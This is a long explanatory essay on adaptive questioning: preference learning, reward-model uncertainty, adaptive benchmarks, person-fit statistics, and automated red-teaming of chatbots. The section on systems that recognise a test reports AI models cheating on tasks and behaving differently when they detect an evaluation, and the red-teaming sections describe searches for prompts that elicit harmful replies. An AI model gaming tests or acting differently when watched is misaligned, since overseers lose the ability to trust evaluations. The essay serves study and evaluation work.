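The experiments in this earlier work used demonstrations instead of questions. A simulated person showed a robot the best path she could think of across a grid with patches of lava, and the robot inferred her reward function from the paths it assumed she had rejected. The researchers generated wrong assumptions at random and compared the robot's posterior with the one it would have reached under the right assumption.

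| Options the robot assumes | If the person considered the best option | If she didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Usually overconfident | Cannot occur |
| Too many | Usually underconfident | Usually underconfident |
| Some missing, some extra | Usually overconfident | No clear tendency |

These tendencies come from only 24 cases per cell, and individual cases can show the opposite. The peanut robot assumes too many options and is overconfident.

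The median performance loss was zero in every cell, so the wrong assumption often left the robot's behaviour unchanged. The average loss was much higher in the bottom right cell, where the maximum loss was about ten times as large as in the neighbouring cells. In the most extreme case, the robot assumes the person chose the worst available option under her true reward function, and learns the opposite of what she wants.

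Freedman and colleagues also proved that some errors cancel on average. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other, each harmful mistake is offset by an equally helpful one and the expected loss is zero. Real mistakes, however, may be more likely in one direction than the other. In one test, the person considered only paths that ended at the square marked as the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as an end point, so she overlooked a path that avoided the lava altogether. The robot became underconfident and performed considerably worse.

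A direct comparison reduces this risk because the system knows which two options it showed, but a person may still overlook part of an option. Robots also often learn from demonstrations before they ask questions, so a misread demonstration can distort the prior used to choose the first questions.

### Missing features and rigid reward functions

In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (September 2026) tested how much a rigid reward function limits what a robot can learn. They designed their method for assistive devices such as exoskeletons, wearable robots that help people walk. The user tries a new setting, and the system measures outcomes such as effort and asks the user whether it is better than the last setting. In the simulations, the users' reward functions were curved and depended on eight outcomes.

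A linear reward function stopped improving while still wrong about more than 10% of new comparisons. A Gaussian process, a flexible model that can fit almost any smooth curve, kept improving under the same query rule. Leaving out outcomes that users cared about sharply increased errors, while including irrelevant ones did only modest harm. Park and Collins therefore recommend keeping any feature that is moderately likely to matter.

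The query rule mattered even with the flexible model. Reaching the 10% error rate took 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with maximizing information gain, and 413 with the researchers' own rule. Their rule rates a question by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty across a whole set of close comparisons. Maximizing information gain did worse than random questions on the easiest comparisons and when the number of outcomes was highest. Park and Collins think it tended to choose questions in regions with little data, where plausible reward functions disagree only because they extrapolate differently.

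Even 413 comparisons would take almost 14 hours at two minutes each. The researchers have not yet tried the method on people. The number of questions needed depends heavily on the precision required, though. When the test left out the closest comparisons, their rule reached the same error rate after about 50 questions.

Ellis and colleagues had already objected to information gain for a related reason. It treats every weight as equally important, even those that affect only a few unusual trajectories, and it doesn't account for where the robot will work. Their method instead picks the question expected to make two reward functions drawn from the posterior agree most closely on a list of target cases. For a robot that asks its questions in a simulator, the list can be real-world trajectories. The method improved the transfer of learned rewards to new settings by up to 85%. It brings the questions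 closer to the target distribution, but it still assumes that some setting of the model predicts people's answers well.

Sometimes the model contains a feature that the person neglected while teaching. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a user who shows a robot how to carry coffee but gives little thought to how close the robot comes to people. Standard active learning would take its prior from these demonstrations, including their mistakes, and use its first questions to correct those mistakes.

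Their robot first sorts the features into three groups, using a statistical check on the demonstrations and a language model's output on which features are relevant. It then builds a new prior that keeps what the demonstrations revealed about the well-taught features, treats every weight as equally plausible for the neglected ones, and keeps the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. With this prior, the usual information-gain rule picks trajectories that differ mainly in the neglected features. In simulations, the learned reward led to behaviour that scored 13.0% better than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. When the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded useful information and started from a worse position.

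The robot can also tell the person which features to concentrate on. The respondent model then assumes that nothing else affects the answer, and the instruction is meant to make the person fit that assumption. In a study with 12 people, the new prior and the instruction each improved the learned reward, and the two worked better together. But the researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test what happens when the list is wrong. Some participants disliked concentrating on one feature and wanted to balance them all.

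In simulations with one neglected feature, the instruction to narrow attention helped for the first few questions, but performance then declined because the answers kept increasing the weight on that feature and contained no information about how to balance it against the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but have not worked out when to do so.

### Annotators who differ

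Language-model developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators, as if one person had answered them all. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring the differences between annotators can bias the reward model. A common remedy is to give each annotator a separate value of β, the rationality parameter in the choice formula.

The system can then choose the annotator as well as the comparison. One answer gives β²*p*(1 − *p*) units of information about the reward gap, so the best annotator depends on the question.

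| Annotator | Information from a tie | Information from a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| β = 2 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

The more consistent annotator is four times as informative on a tie. She is less informative on the clear comparison, because she would almost always choose the better answer whether the gap were 3 or 4. An adaptive system that knew both values of β would therefore send her the close comparisons.

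This works if annotators share the same preferences and differ only in consistency. If they disagree about what is good, the formula misrepresents their preferences. Suppose half of the annotators have a reward gap of 3 in favour of a blunt answer and the other half have the same gap in favour of a tactful one. Together they choose each answer half the time, so a pooled model rates the pair as a perfect tie, as if no annotator had a preference. A rule based on Fisher information will then keep selecting similar pairs. In a model with one shared reward function, an annotator who holds a minority view may also appear unreliable. Her estimated β would then be low, and a system that favours reliable annotators would query her less often.

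Some newer models let an annotator's consistency vary with the topic, or fit a separate reward function to each person or group. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers using a richer model still have to choose what to estimate, which could be the average preference, the preferences of each group, or a compromise that no group strongly opposes. The target distribution therefore has to specify whose answers count as well as which questions matter.

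### How good are reward models' uncertainty estimates?

An active rule needs an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, but a neural network doesn't provide an exact posterior, so developers approximate one. Some train several copies of part of the network and measure how much their scores differ, while others put a simple Bayesian model on top of a fixed network. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four such methods on several training sets and model sizes. No method was consistently best, and the network's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the network fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model, but most earlier work had started from general-purpose networks.

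Predicted and actual choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points on average for the two network sizes examined in detail. Small models were slightly overconfident in their most certain predictions. The researchers also attribute the diminishing returns from larger models to overconfidence. They used a standard benchmark and did not test active learning. A model's uncertainty estimates could be less accurate on the unusual comparisons that active learning selects.

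The way disagreement is measured affects which questions such a rule would choose. Choices depend only on differences in reward, so two copies of a network can agree on every comparison even if one scores every answer five points higher. Their scores for any single answer then differ by five points, which looks like great uncertainty, although no comparison could resolve it. *RewardUQ* describes a training penalty that keeps the scores centred on zero, and notes that developers often overlook this step.

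The other detail concerns the Bayesian method. For an answer with features φ, its uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{\phi^{\top} H^{-1} \phi}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i \Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over the comparisons so far and λ sets the strength of the prior. The exact version multiplies each term by *p*(1 − *p*), but developers often leave this factor out because updating it is slow. Without it, *H* contains no answers at all. If every annotator had chosen the other option, each Δφ would change sign and the products would stay the same. As with the straight line fitted to a curve, the reported uncertainty then shrinks at the same rate however badly the model fits.

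### Tests against random selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) tested active selection directly and found almost no benefit. The researchers trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model from comparisons without a separate reward model. The models produced new answers throughout training, and other AI models judged them. The active rule picked the prompts on which a model was least certain what to write, and then the pairs of answers with the largest reward gap implied by the model's own probabilities. Compared with choosing pairs at random, this did not consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained model to the original, and each round took about 20 times as long.

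Active selection did help one fragile model. When Gemma-2B was trained on random pairs to be harmless, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 or 12 percentage points, depending on the judge. The drops varied widely between runs, some of which collapsed. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The difference between random and active selection was much smaller for the stronger models. Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model already produces such informative answers that random pairs are good enough. However, their rule gave priority to pairs with large gaps, so the result is little evidence about rules that select near-ties.

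Other recent results are positive. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) ranked comparisons by a model's implied reward gap and kept the difficult ones, where the gap was small. Training on the 10% of the data selected this way beat five other selection methods, and it beat training on all the data in more than 67.5% of cases. But people had already judged every pair, so the method saves computation but not human effort. Zhao and Jun also report that reward models trained using their rule for near-ties were more accurate than those trained using existing methods.

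| Study | Comparisons selected | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Uncertain prompts, large reward gaps | Random pairs | No consistent gain |
| *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* | Small reward gaps, already judged | Five other methods and the full data set | Better than all five, and usually better than the full set |
| Zhao and Jun | Near-ties with uncertain winners | Existing methods | More accurate reward models |
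| Du, Zhang and colleagues | Most informative after allowing for judge bias | Same design without the allowance | 29.1% smaller loss |

The studies measured different things, so the negative result doesn't contradict the positive ones. Only Oh and colleagues tested selection while the language model was changing, and they judged it by the finished model. The positive results for Zhao and Jun's rule concern the reward model and choices made with it. In all four studies, the answers came from existing data sets, simulations or AI judges, so none could show whether people answer differently when an adaptive rule gives them many close choices in a row.

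## What does this mean for adaptive red-teaming of AI systems?

Red-teaming an AI system means looking for prompts that make it fail before its users find them. In automated red-teaming, a program sends prompts to the system, a judge labels each reply as acceptable or harmful, and the program uses the labels to choose the next prompts. This works like an adaptive exam designed to find wrong answers.

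In red-teaming, a reply counts as harmful if people would consider it harmful, and a failure matters more if many users will run into it. Asking people is slow, so developers replace raters and users with models. A third model, the surrogate, predicts where the tested system will fail.

| Model | Stands in for | Model of a human? | Effect on the search when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | People who would rate the replies | Yes | Draws it towards safe replies that look harmful, and away from failures the judge misses |
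| Simulated user | People who will use the system | Yes | Fills it with conversations that users rarely have, and leaves out some that they do have |
| Surrogate | The tested system | No | Keeps it away from prompts that wrongly look safe |

The surrogate corresponds to the respondent model because it predicts the answers and guides the choice of questions. The judge records the answers, and the simulated user supplies the target distribution.

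### Early searches

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee et al., 2023) uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate. The program first sends the target model a random sample from a pool of prompts, and a classifier scores the replies. The program fits the Gaussian process to these scores and predicts the scores of prompts it has not sent yet. It then sends the batch with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a prompt should beat the best score so far, and repeats until it has used up its query budget.

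This rule selects prompts to get high scores rather than an accurate picture of the system, so the prompts are unrepresentative by design. To avoid collecting near-copies of one failure, the program also measures how much the wording of the successful prompts overlaps, and gives novelty more weight if the overlap is too high.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel and colleagues (2024) introduce diversity earlier. They generate a varied list of goals, each with its own criterion for success, and then train a language model to write prompts that meet them. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewarding prompts for differing in meaning from earlier ones encourages variety at first but works less well as optimization proceeds. Varied prompts also don't guarantee varied failures, since the judge can score many different prompts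 as successful because of the same mistake.

### Finding failures and counting them

Suppose a chatbot receives ten kinds of prompt equally often. It gives a harmful reply to 10% of questions about medicine doses and to 0.1% of prompts of every other kind, including questions about household chemicals. Its true failure rate is therefore 1.09%. The table shows what a tester with a perfect judge would find with 1,000 prompts.

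| Prompts sent | Failures found, on average | Failure rate among these prompts | Runs with no failure on doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each kind | 11 | 1.09% | 0.003% |
| 910 on doses, 10 of each other kind | 91 | 9.1% | Practically none |
| 910 on household chemicals, 10 of each other kind | 2 | 0.2% | 35% |

The search that concentrates on doses is the best way to find failures, giving developers 91 harmful replies to learn from instead of 11. But its raw failure rate is more than eight times the true rate, so it should not be read as the risk to users. The search that concentrates on household chemicals finds almost no failures, and its raw rate is less than a fifth of the true rate.

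The tester can correct both rates by reweighting, which here means averaging the failure rates of the ten kinds of prompt with equal weight, however many prompts each kind received. Over many runs, the corrected rate averages 1.09% for either search, but a single run can be far off. The search on household chemicals includes only 10 questions about doses, and in 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰) none of them fails. The corrected estimate is then usually below 0.05%. If one fails, the estimate is about 1%, and if two fail, about 2%. The standard error is 0.99 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for 1,000 prompts drawn at random, so this search would need about 9,000 prompts to be as precise as the random sample.

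Even the search that found the real problem does not give a better estimate than random prompts. After reweighting, its standard error is 0.32 points, because one failure among the 10 prompts of other kinds moves the estimate by a point. The search is also less likely to find other problems, with a 9% chance of finding at least one failure unrelated to doses, compared with 59% for the evenly spread prompts.

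### How a judge misleads the search

A search could concentrate on household chemicals because the judge mistakes safety advice for harm. *SARSteer* (2025) compares an AI judge's verdicts with human labels on 500 replies. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 replies that people considered unsafe, but it wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and continued with harmless related content, such as why the request was dangerous or how to prevent the harm.

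A judge's error rate also depends on which replies it sees. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a person checked an AI judge on 855 pairs of replies. In each pair, an AI agent had answered once with a memory of earlier tasks and once without.

| | Safe replies wrongly flagged | Unsafe replies missed | Failure rate according to the judge | Failure rate according to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
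| Without memory | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 4 of 83 | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| With memory | 112 of 678 (16.5%) | 2 of 177 | 33.6% | 20.7% |

Memory made the agent less safe in this sample, but unsafe behavior increased by 11 percentage points according to the person's labels and by 20 according to the judge's. Adjusting the judge's labels with a single error rate would not have corrected this difference.

If the chatbot's judge has the same two error rates, its labels can steer the search to the wrong topic. Suppose the judge catches every real failure but wrongly flags 4.5% of safe replies about doses and 16.5% of safe replies about household chemicals. It then flags 14.1% of all replies about doses and 16.6% of those about chemicals, so a search that follows its labels settles on chemicals, where real failures are rarer. More prompts don't help, because they only strengthen the surrogate's correct prediction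 that replies about chemicals get flagged. If people later check all the replies, they find the 0.2% failure rate shown in the last row of the earlier table.

A search with many attempts can produce false alarms even with a very accurate judge. Suppose the tested system never fails, the judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, and the tester counts a request as a successful attack if the judge flags any reply to it. If the errors are independent, the measured success rate would be 63% with 1,000 replies per request and nearly 100% with 10,000.

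*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in real searches. The researchers ran five existing methods against four open-weight models and used an automatic judge to flag replies that seemed harmful. People labeled 6,642 of the flagged replies and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) In one comparison, a method that generates many replies per request, up to 10,000 in this study, looked the most successful. It was the least successful after the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. Replies also did not become clearly more harmful, in people's judgment, as the searches progressed.

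The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful. The judges did little better than chance. One of the four correctly classified 45% of one model's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of another's. The researchers attribute this to searches producing stranger replies than the ones developers use to validate judges. These figures would be higher for a system's ordinary output, because the sample contains only replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful and so leaves out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right.

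For the same reason, the study can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed. Misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because people usually review only what the judge has flagged. The surrogate also treats a missed failure as a safe reply, so it steers the search away from similar prompts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to detect cheating by AI models, and it describes the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

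Using several judges is a common precaution, but it works only if they make different mistakes. For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three of the four judges were wrong about a reply, the fourth could be right as little as 17% of the time. Judges can also disagree so much that a majority means little. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports results based on the majority vote of three AI judges. They were unanimous on only about 22% of some 280,000 replies, whereas three judges choosing between two labels by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time.

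Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harmful. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 replies and settled their differences, but still considered 108 of them ambiguous or only partly harmful. On the 132 clear cases, two widely used automatic judges matched the human label 103 and 102 times. The researchers deliberately included many replies on which such judges disagreed, and they warn against reading the sample's proportions as failure rates.

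### When the surrogate is wrong

A search can also go wrong when the judge is perfect. Suppose the tester sends 10 prompts of each kind and then always continues with the kind that has the highest failure rate so far. In about 3% of runs, the chatbot fails on none of the questions about doses but fails on at least one prompt of another kind. The search then never returns to doses, because their observed failure rate stays at zero and the other kind's rate stays above it.

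A surrogate that allows for uncertainty avoids this problem. For example, it might add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record of each kind of prompt. The estimated failure rate is then 1 in 12 for doses, after 10 safe replies, and 2 in 12 for the kind with one failure. After 13 more prompts of that kind without a failure, its estimate falls below 1 in 12 and the search tries the other kinds again.

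Lee and colleagues' Gaussian process also estimates uncertainty, but it assumes that similar prompts get similar scores. If a system fails only on a narrow group of prompts, safe replies to the prompts around them lead the Gaussian process to predict with little uncertainty that the whole area is safe. Expected improvement is then low for the prompts that would show the error, as with the neglected question in Ma and colleagues' two-question example.

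### Simulated users and real ones

A simulated user is often another language model that writes the person's side of a conversation. If it asks about doses in 2% of conversations while real users do so in 10%, a tester who weights the results by how often the simulated user raises each topic will estimate the chatbot's failure rate at 0.30% instead of 1.09%. Running more simulated conversations makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. If the simulated user never asks about doses, the estimate is 0.1%, and reweighting those conversations can't correct it.

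Testers can reuse what real users wrote instead of inventing users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and having a new model write its own. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations and predicted how often models would show each of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour after release. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, they registered the predictions in advance. The median error was a factor of 1.5, such as predicting 15 cases per 100,000 when the real figure was 10. For behaviours whose frequency changed considerably between models, this method was more accurate than using deliberately challenging prompts, as the chatbot example would suggest.

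Replayed conversations come from past users, who may differ from future ones. Predictions based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's own recent data. WildChat is two to three years older than the traffic it was used to predict, and OpenAI reports in a companion article that the WildChat predictions were worst where people's use of AI had changed most, especially for technical tasks and agents. In the original study, though, the largest errors came mostly from failing to reproduce the conditions in which the model works, such as its access to web searches and files, rather than from changes in users.

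The method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Finding it requires a deliberate search for failures, though that search can't show how often the failure occurs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats adversarial auditing separately from fixed tests and from monitoring during training and deployment.

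### Benchmarks that adapt to the model

Some researchers use adaptive selection to measure AI systems' general ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted an item response model with difficulty and discrimination parameters to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. It then used Fisher information to choose questions for six other models at various stages of training.

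With ten questions per benchmark, Hofmann and colleagues' method predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark to within 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an existing way of choosing ten questions. Against a carefully chosen fixed set of 143 questions, it predicted ranks only slightly better (8.6 places compared with 8.7), but its scores still fluctuated less than a third as much from one stage of training to the next. The researchers attribute the better predictions to scoring with the item response model, and the steadier scores to adaptive selection.

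*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, ATLAS, built with a three-parameter model and results from more than 3,000 language models. ATLAS asks between 30 and 500 questions, stopping once the standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it needed an average of 41 questions from a bank of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions.

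How many questions adaptive testing saves depends on what the tester wants to know. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, 70 adaptive questions estimated ability as accurately as 100 random ones. But when Li and colleagues used the answers to predict what share of the whole benchmark a model would solve, the adaptive test was off by 3.9 percentage points and the random one by 2.6. The example of the test-taker who guesses showed the same difference between estimating ability and predicting answers on the target distribution.

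The reported precision may also be too optimistic. If errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 0.1, the average absolute error should be about 0.08. When exams were set to stop at that standard error, the average was between 0.150 and 0.157 on three of the five benchmarks. Part of the gap may come from models that reached the 500-question limit before reaching that standard error, or from the different statistical method that Li and colleagues used for the whole bank. Overestimated discrimination may also contribute, because it makes adaptive exams stop too soon. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 in 41 questions requires an average estimated discrimination of more than 3.

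### Overused questions and contamination

Li and colleagues report that average item exposure stayed below 12% and that two models had 11–24% of their questions in common. They interpret this as broad use of the question banks, but the HellaSwag figures suggest that ATLAS used only a small part of that bank. If ATLAS used all 5,600 questions equally often, each would have an exposure rate of 0.5% in a 30-question test. The reported average is 4.8%, which makes sense only if it leaves out questions that no model received. That would mean ATLAS used about 630 questions, or 11% of the bank. Two models shared about four of their 30 questions on average, roughly 25 times as many as they would with equal use.

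An average exposure rate also doesn't reveal how often the most exposed questions are used. ATLAS gives every model the same first question, then chooses at random among the five most informative ones. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) recommends monitoring the highest exposure rate of any item, both overall and within each ability level. For comparison, *S2A3* (2026) describes a high-stakes test for people that has a target maximum exposure rate of 1% and came close to it in simulations.

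Exposure matters for AI systems because test questions can end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a company keeps the 30 HellaSwag questions that one of its models received and trains its next model on them. About 14% of the questions on the new model's test would then have been in its training data. If the test used every question in the bank equally often, the figure would be 0.5%. Limiting exposure helps only if the bank is private. Anyone can download all of HellaSwag, so a developer could train a model on every question without first testing one.

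The item parameters can also go out of date as new models are released. Li and colleagues estimated the parameters for ARC, a set of science questions, from models released before May 2024, then tested later models. Under the strictest stopping rule, the average error in the ability estimates rose from 0.084 to 0.126. Contamination could explain some of this increase, but the questions that are hard for newer models may also differ from those that were hard for older ones.

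*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety tests. This suits a tester who wants to compare the general safety of models, but not one who is looking for rare failures. If a system fails on a prompt only once in 1,000 attempts, the prompt's Fisher information is 0.001 at a discrimination of 1, compared with a maximum of 0.25. The rule will almost never choose that prompt, however serious the failure would be. If an AI judge scores the replies, its mistakes also affect the item parameters. For example, if only the stronger models explain their refusals and the judge mislabels these explanations as harmful, the judge's error will look like a real difference between the models.

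### Systems that recognize a test

AI systems may answer differently when they classify a conversation as a test, so a surrogate fitted to their answers may predict their behaviour only in tests. In OpenAI's deployment study, GPT-5.2 classified material from traditional evaluations as a test almost 100% of the time, compared with 5.1% for replayed conversations and 5.4% for real ones. Testers look for signs of this partly by reading a model's written reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

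The effect can also make a system look less safe. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results considerably, in opposite directions for the correct purpose and a false one.

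*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment using a task that tempts models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative. It is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added sentence revealed that the task was a test and also hinted at what it measured.

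## How can one tell during questioning that the model is wrong?

In a long adaptive exam, the one-parameter model overestimates the ability of a test-taker who guesses. She still answers half of her items correctly, as the model predicts, so her share of correct answers gives the examiner no reason to doubt the model.

Adaptively collected data often provide little evidence that the model is wrong. An information-seeking rule concentrates on questions that bear on the model's uncertain parameters, and in an exam those are the items with a predicted success rate of 50%. Neither a right nor a wrong answer to such an item is evidence against the model. A wrong answer to an item with a predicted success rate of 99% would be strong evidence against it, but the rule rarely selects such items because their expected information gain is negligible. In the two-experiment example by Ma and colleagues,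 the rule never selects the experiment that would expose the error. A tester who wants to check the model therefore usually has to add questions that the rule would not choose.

### Catch questions

The easiest check to add is a catch question, one so simple that anyone paying attention gets it right. For surveys, *A Two-Step Method Based on lz\* for Identifying Effortful Respondents* describes bogus items and items that state which answer to give. Vision researchers use very strong stimuli for the same purpose, as in *Psychophysics with children*.

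A few catch questions detect only severe inattention. Someone who answers at random on 10% of two-choice trials gets only 5% of all trials wrong, because half of the random answers are right. They therefore have a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of a perfect record on 16 catch trials.

| Share of trials answered at random | Chance of no error in 16 catch trials | Catch trials needed for a 95% chance of an error |
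|---|---|---|
| 4% | 72% | 149 |
| 10% | 44% | 59 |
| 20% | 19% | 29 |
| 40% | 3% | 14 |

Even after 16 correct answers, the tester can't rule out a lapse rate of about a third. Questions with more options help a little. With four options, a person who answers 10% of trials at random still gets all 16 right 29% of the time.

Catch questions also test only one assumption. The guessing test-taker would pass all of them because she never fails an easy item. A failed catch question can mislead too. If a vision researcher used a very large disparity as the catch trial in a depth perception test, people who perform worse at large disparities would appear inattentive.

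### Asking the same question twice

If a person answers the same question twice, her answers are independent, and the model gives one answer a probability *p*, the two answers should differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 9.5% when *p* is 0.95. More frequent contradictions suggest that she is noisier than the model assumes, or that her preferences have changed. In the kidney-allocation study, people contradicted themselves on some repeated questions more often than expected under a model that gave their usual choice a 98% probability.

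Repeating questions is also useful where adaptive questions cluster. If ten pairs of options are exact ties under the fitted model, a person who answers them all twice should contradict herself about five times, and the chance that she never does is 1 in 1,024. Perfect consistency would suggest that she cares about a feature the model leaves out, or that she remembers her first answers. Spacing the repeats well apart makes memory a less likely explanation.

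A weak influence is much harder to find this way. The annotator who gives neat formatting a weight of 0.3 chooses the neater of two otherwise tied answers 57% of the time. Her repeated answers therefore agree 51% of the time instead of 50%, a difference too small to detect with any practical number of repeats.

### A random reserve

A more general check is to draw some questions at random from the target distribution and not use their answers to select other questions or update the posterior. The model's errors on these questions are a fair sample of its errors across that distribution.

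Sometimes a single reserve question is enough to show that the model is wrong. For the line through the origin fitted only at *x* = 1, with σ = 0.1, one observation at *x* = 0.5 would typically be 2.5 standard deviations from the prediction.

Right-or-wrong answers contain less information. After a long adaptive test, the model predicts that the guesser will solve 53% of the earlier mix of easy and hard target items, and she solves 57%. The gap is small because the model's errors on the two kinds of item partly cancel. It is larger on the hard items, where the model predicts 21% and she solves 34%, but the tester would still need about 90 hard items in the reserve for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. That is too many for one person, but 90 people who guess in the same way could answer one each.

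A reliability diagram compares predicted and actual rates separately for likely and unlikely answers. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, drew one halfway through a live experiment in which 200 people took an adaptive trivia test. The computer recorded the predicted chance of success before each answer, and the researchers sorted the predictions into eight equal ranges. The predictions were good but slightly underconfident, because actual success rates were somewhat closer to 0 or 100% than predicted. The researchers concluded that a model with steeper response curves might fit better. In a second experiment, which looked for questions that distinguish people with and without a college education, the predictions were slightly worse.

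Gautheron and colleagues checked the predictions for the questions their adaptive procedure had chosen. The guesser would pass such a check in the long run, but the same diagram drawn from reserve questions would show the error.

### Person-fit statistics

Exam developers also look for misfit in the answers they already have. A person-fit statistic measures how unusual someone's pattern of right and wrong answers is under the model. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, describes one of the most popular, *l*<sub>z</sub>:

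$$l_z = \frac{\sum_i (X_i - P_i)\,w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,P_i(1-P_i)}}, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}$$

*X* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *P* is the model's probability of a right answer. Large negative values indicate misfit. The table shows the calculation for two people who each solve three of the same six items and therefore get the same ability estimate from the one-parameter model.

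| *P* | Weight *w* | Ann's answer | Contribution | Ben's answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | Right | 0.22 | Wrong | −1.98 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | Right | 0.28 | Right | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Right | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Wrong | 0 | Wrong | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | Wrong | 0.28 | Wrong | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | Wrong | 0.22 | Right | −1.98 |

The contributions add up to 0.99 for Ann and −3.40 for Ben. The denominator is 1.22, so *l*<sub>z</sub> is 0.82 for Ann and −2.79 for Ben, who failed the easiest item and solved the hardest.

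If *l*<sub>z</sub> followed a standard normal distribution, a value as low as Ben's would occur by chance 0.3% of the time. With only six items, the normal curve is a poor approximation, and the true figure at that ability is 1.7%. A tester who relied on the normal curve would raise too many false alarms.

A further complication is that the tester has to estimate ability from the same answers. Tom Snijders published a correction for this in 2001. Sinharay found that a widely used version of the correction includes an unnecessary adjustment that raises the false-alarm rate. In simulations with a nominal rate of 1%, the actual rate for 12-item tests was 1.6% with the adjustment and 1.2% without it. For 72-item tests, the rates were 1.3% and 1.1%.

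When few people cheat, most of those flagged can be innocent even if the false-positive rate is only 1.2%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test-takers cheated and the statistic catches half of them. It would flag 50 cheats and about 119 honest people, so seven in ten of those flagged would be innocent. Sinharay advises against treating person-fit statistics as stand-alone evidence of fraud and recommends combining them with sources such as seating charts, video and interviews.

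### Why adaptive exams need a different statistic

In the table, the two items with even odds contribute nothing to *l*<sub>z</sub>, whatever the answers. A well-aimed adaptive exam consists almost entirely of such items, so the answers barely affect the statistic. *The null distribution of person-fit statistics for conventional and adaptive tests* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 1999) reports simulations in which neither *l*<sub>z</sub> nor Snijders's corrected version followed its theoretical distribution in adaptive tests.

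Their alternative comes from factory quality control. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the differences between actual and predicted answers. In *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items* (2000), they define an upper and a lower total after item *k* of a test with *N* items:

$$C^+_k = \max\big(0,\; C^+_{k-1} + T_k\big), \qquad C^-_k = \min\big(0,\; C^-_{k-1} + T_k\big), \qquad T_k = \frac{X_k - P_k}{N}$$

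Both totals start at zero, and the tester flags the person if either crosses a preset bound. For example, suppose a test-taker reaches a batch of leaked items in a 20-item exam and solves six in a row, each with a predicted 50% chance of success. These answers raise the upper total by 6 × 0.5/20, or 0.15, but add nothing to *l*<sub>z</sub>. The computer can calculate the totals during the exam if it uses the ability estimate from before each answer.

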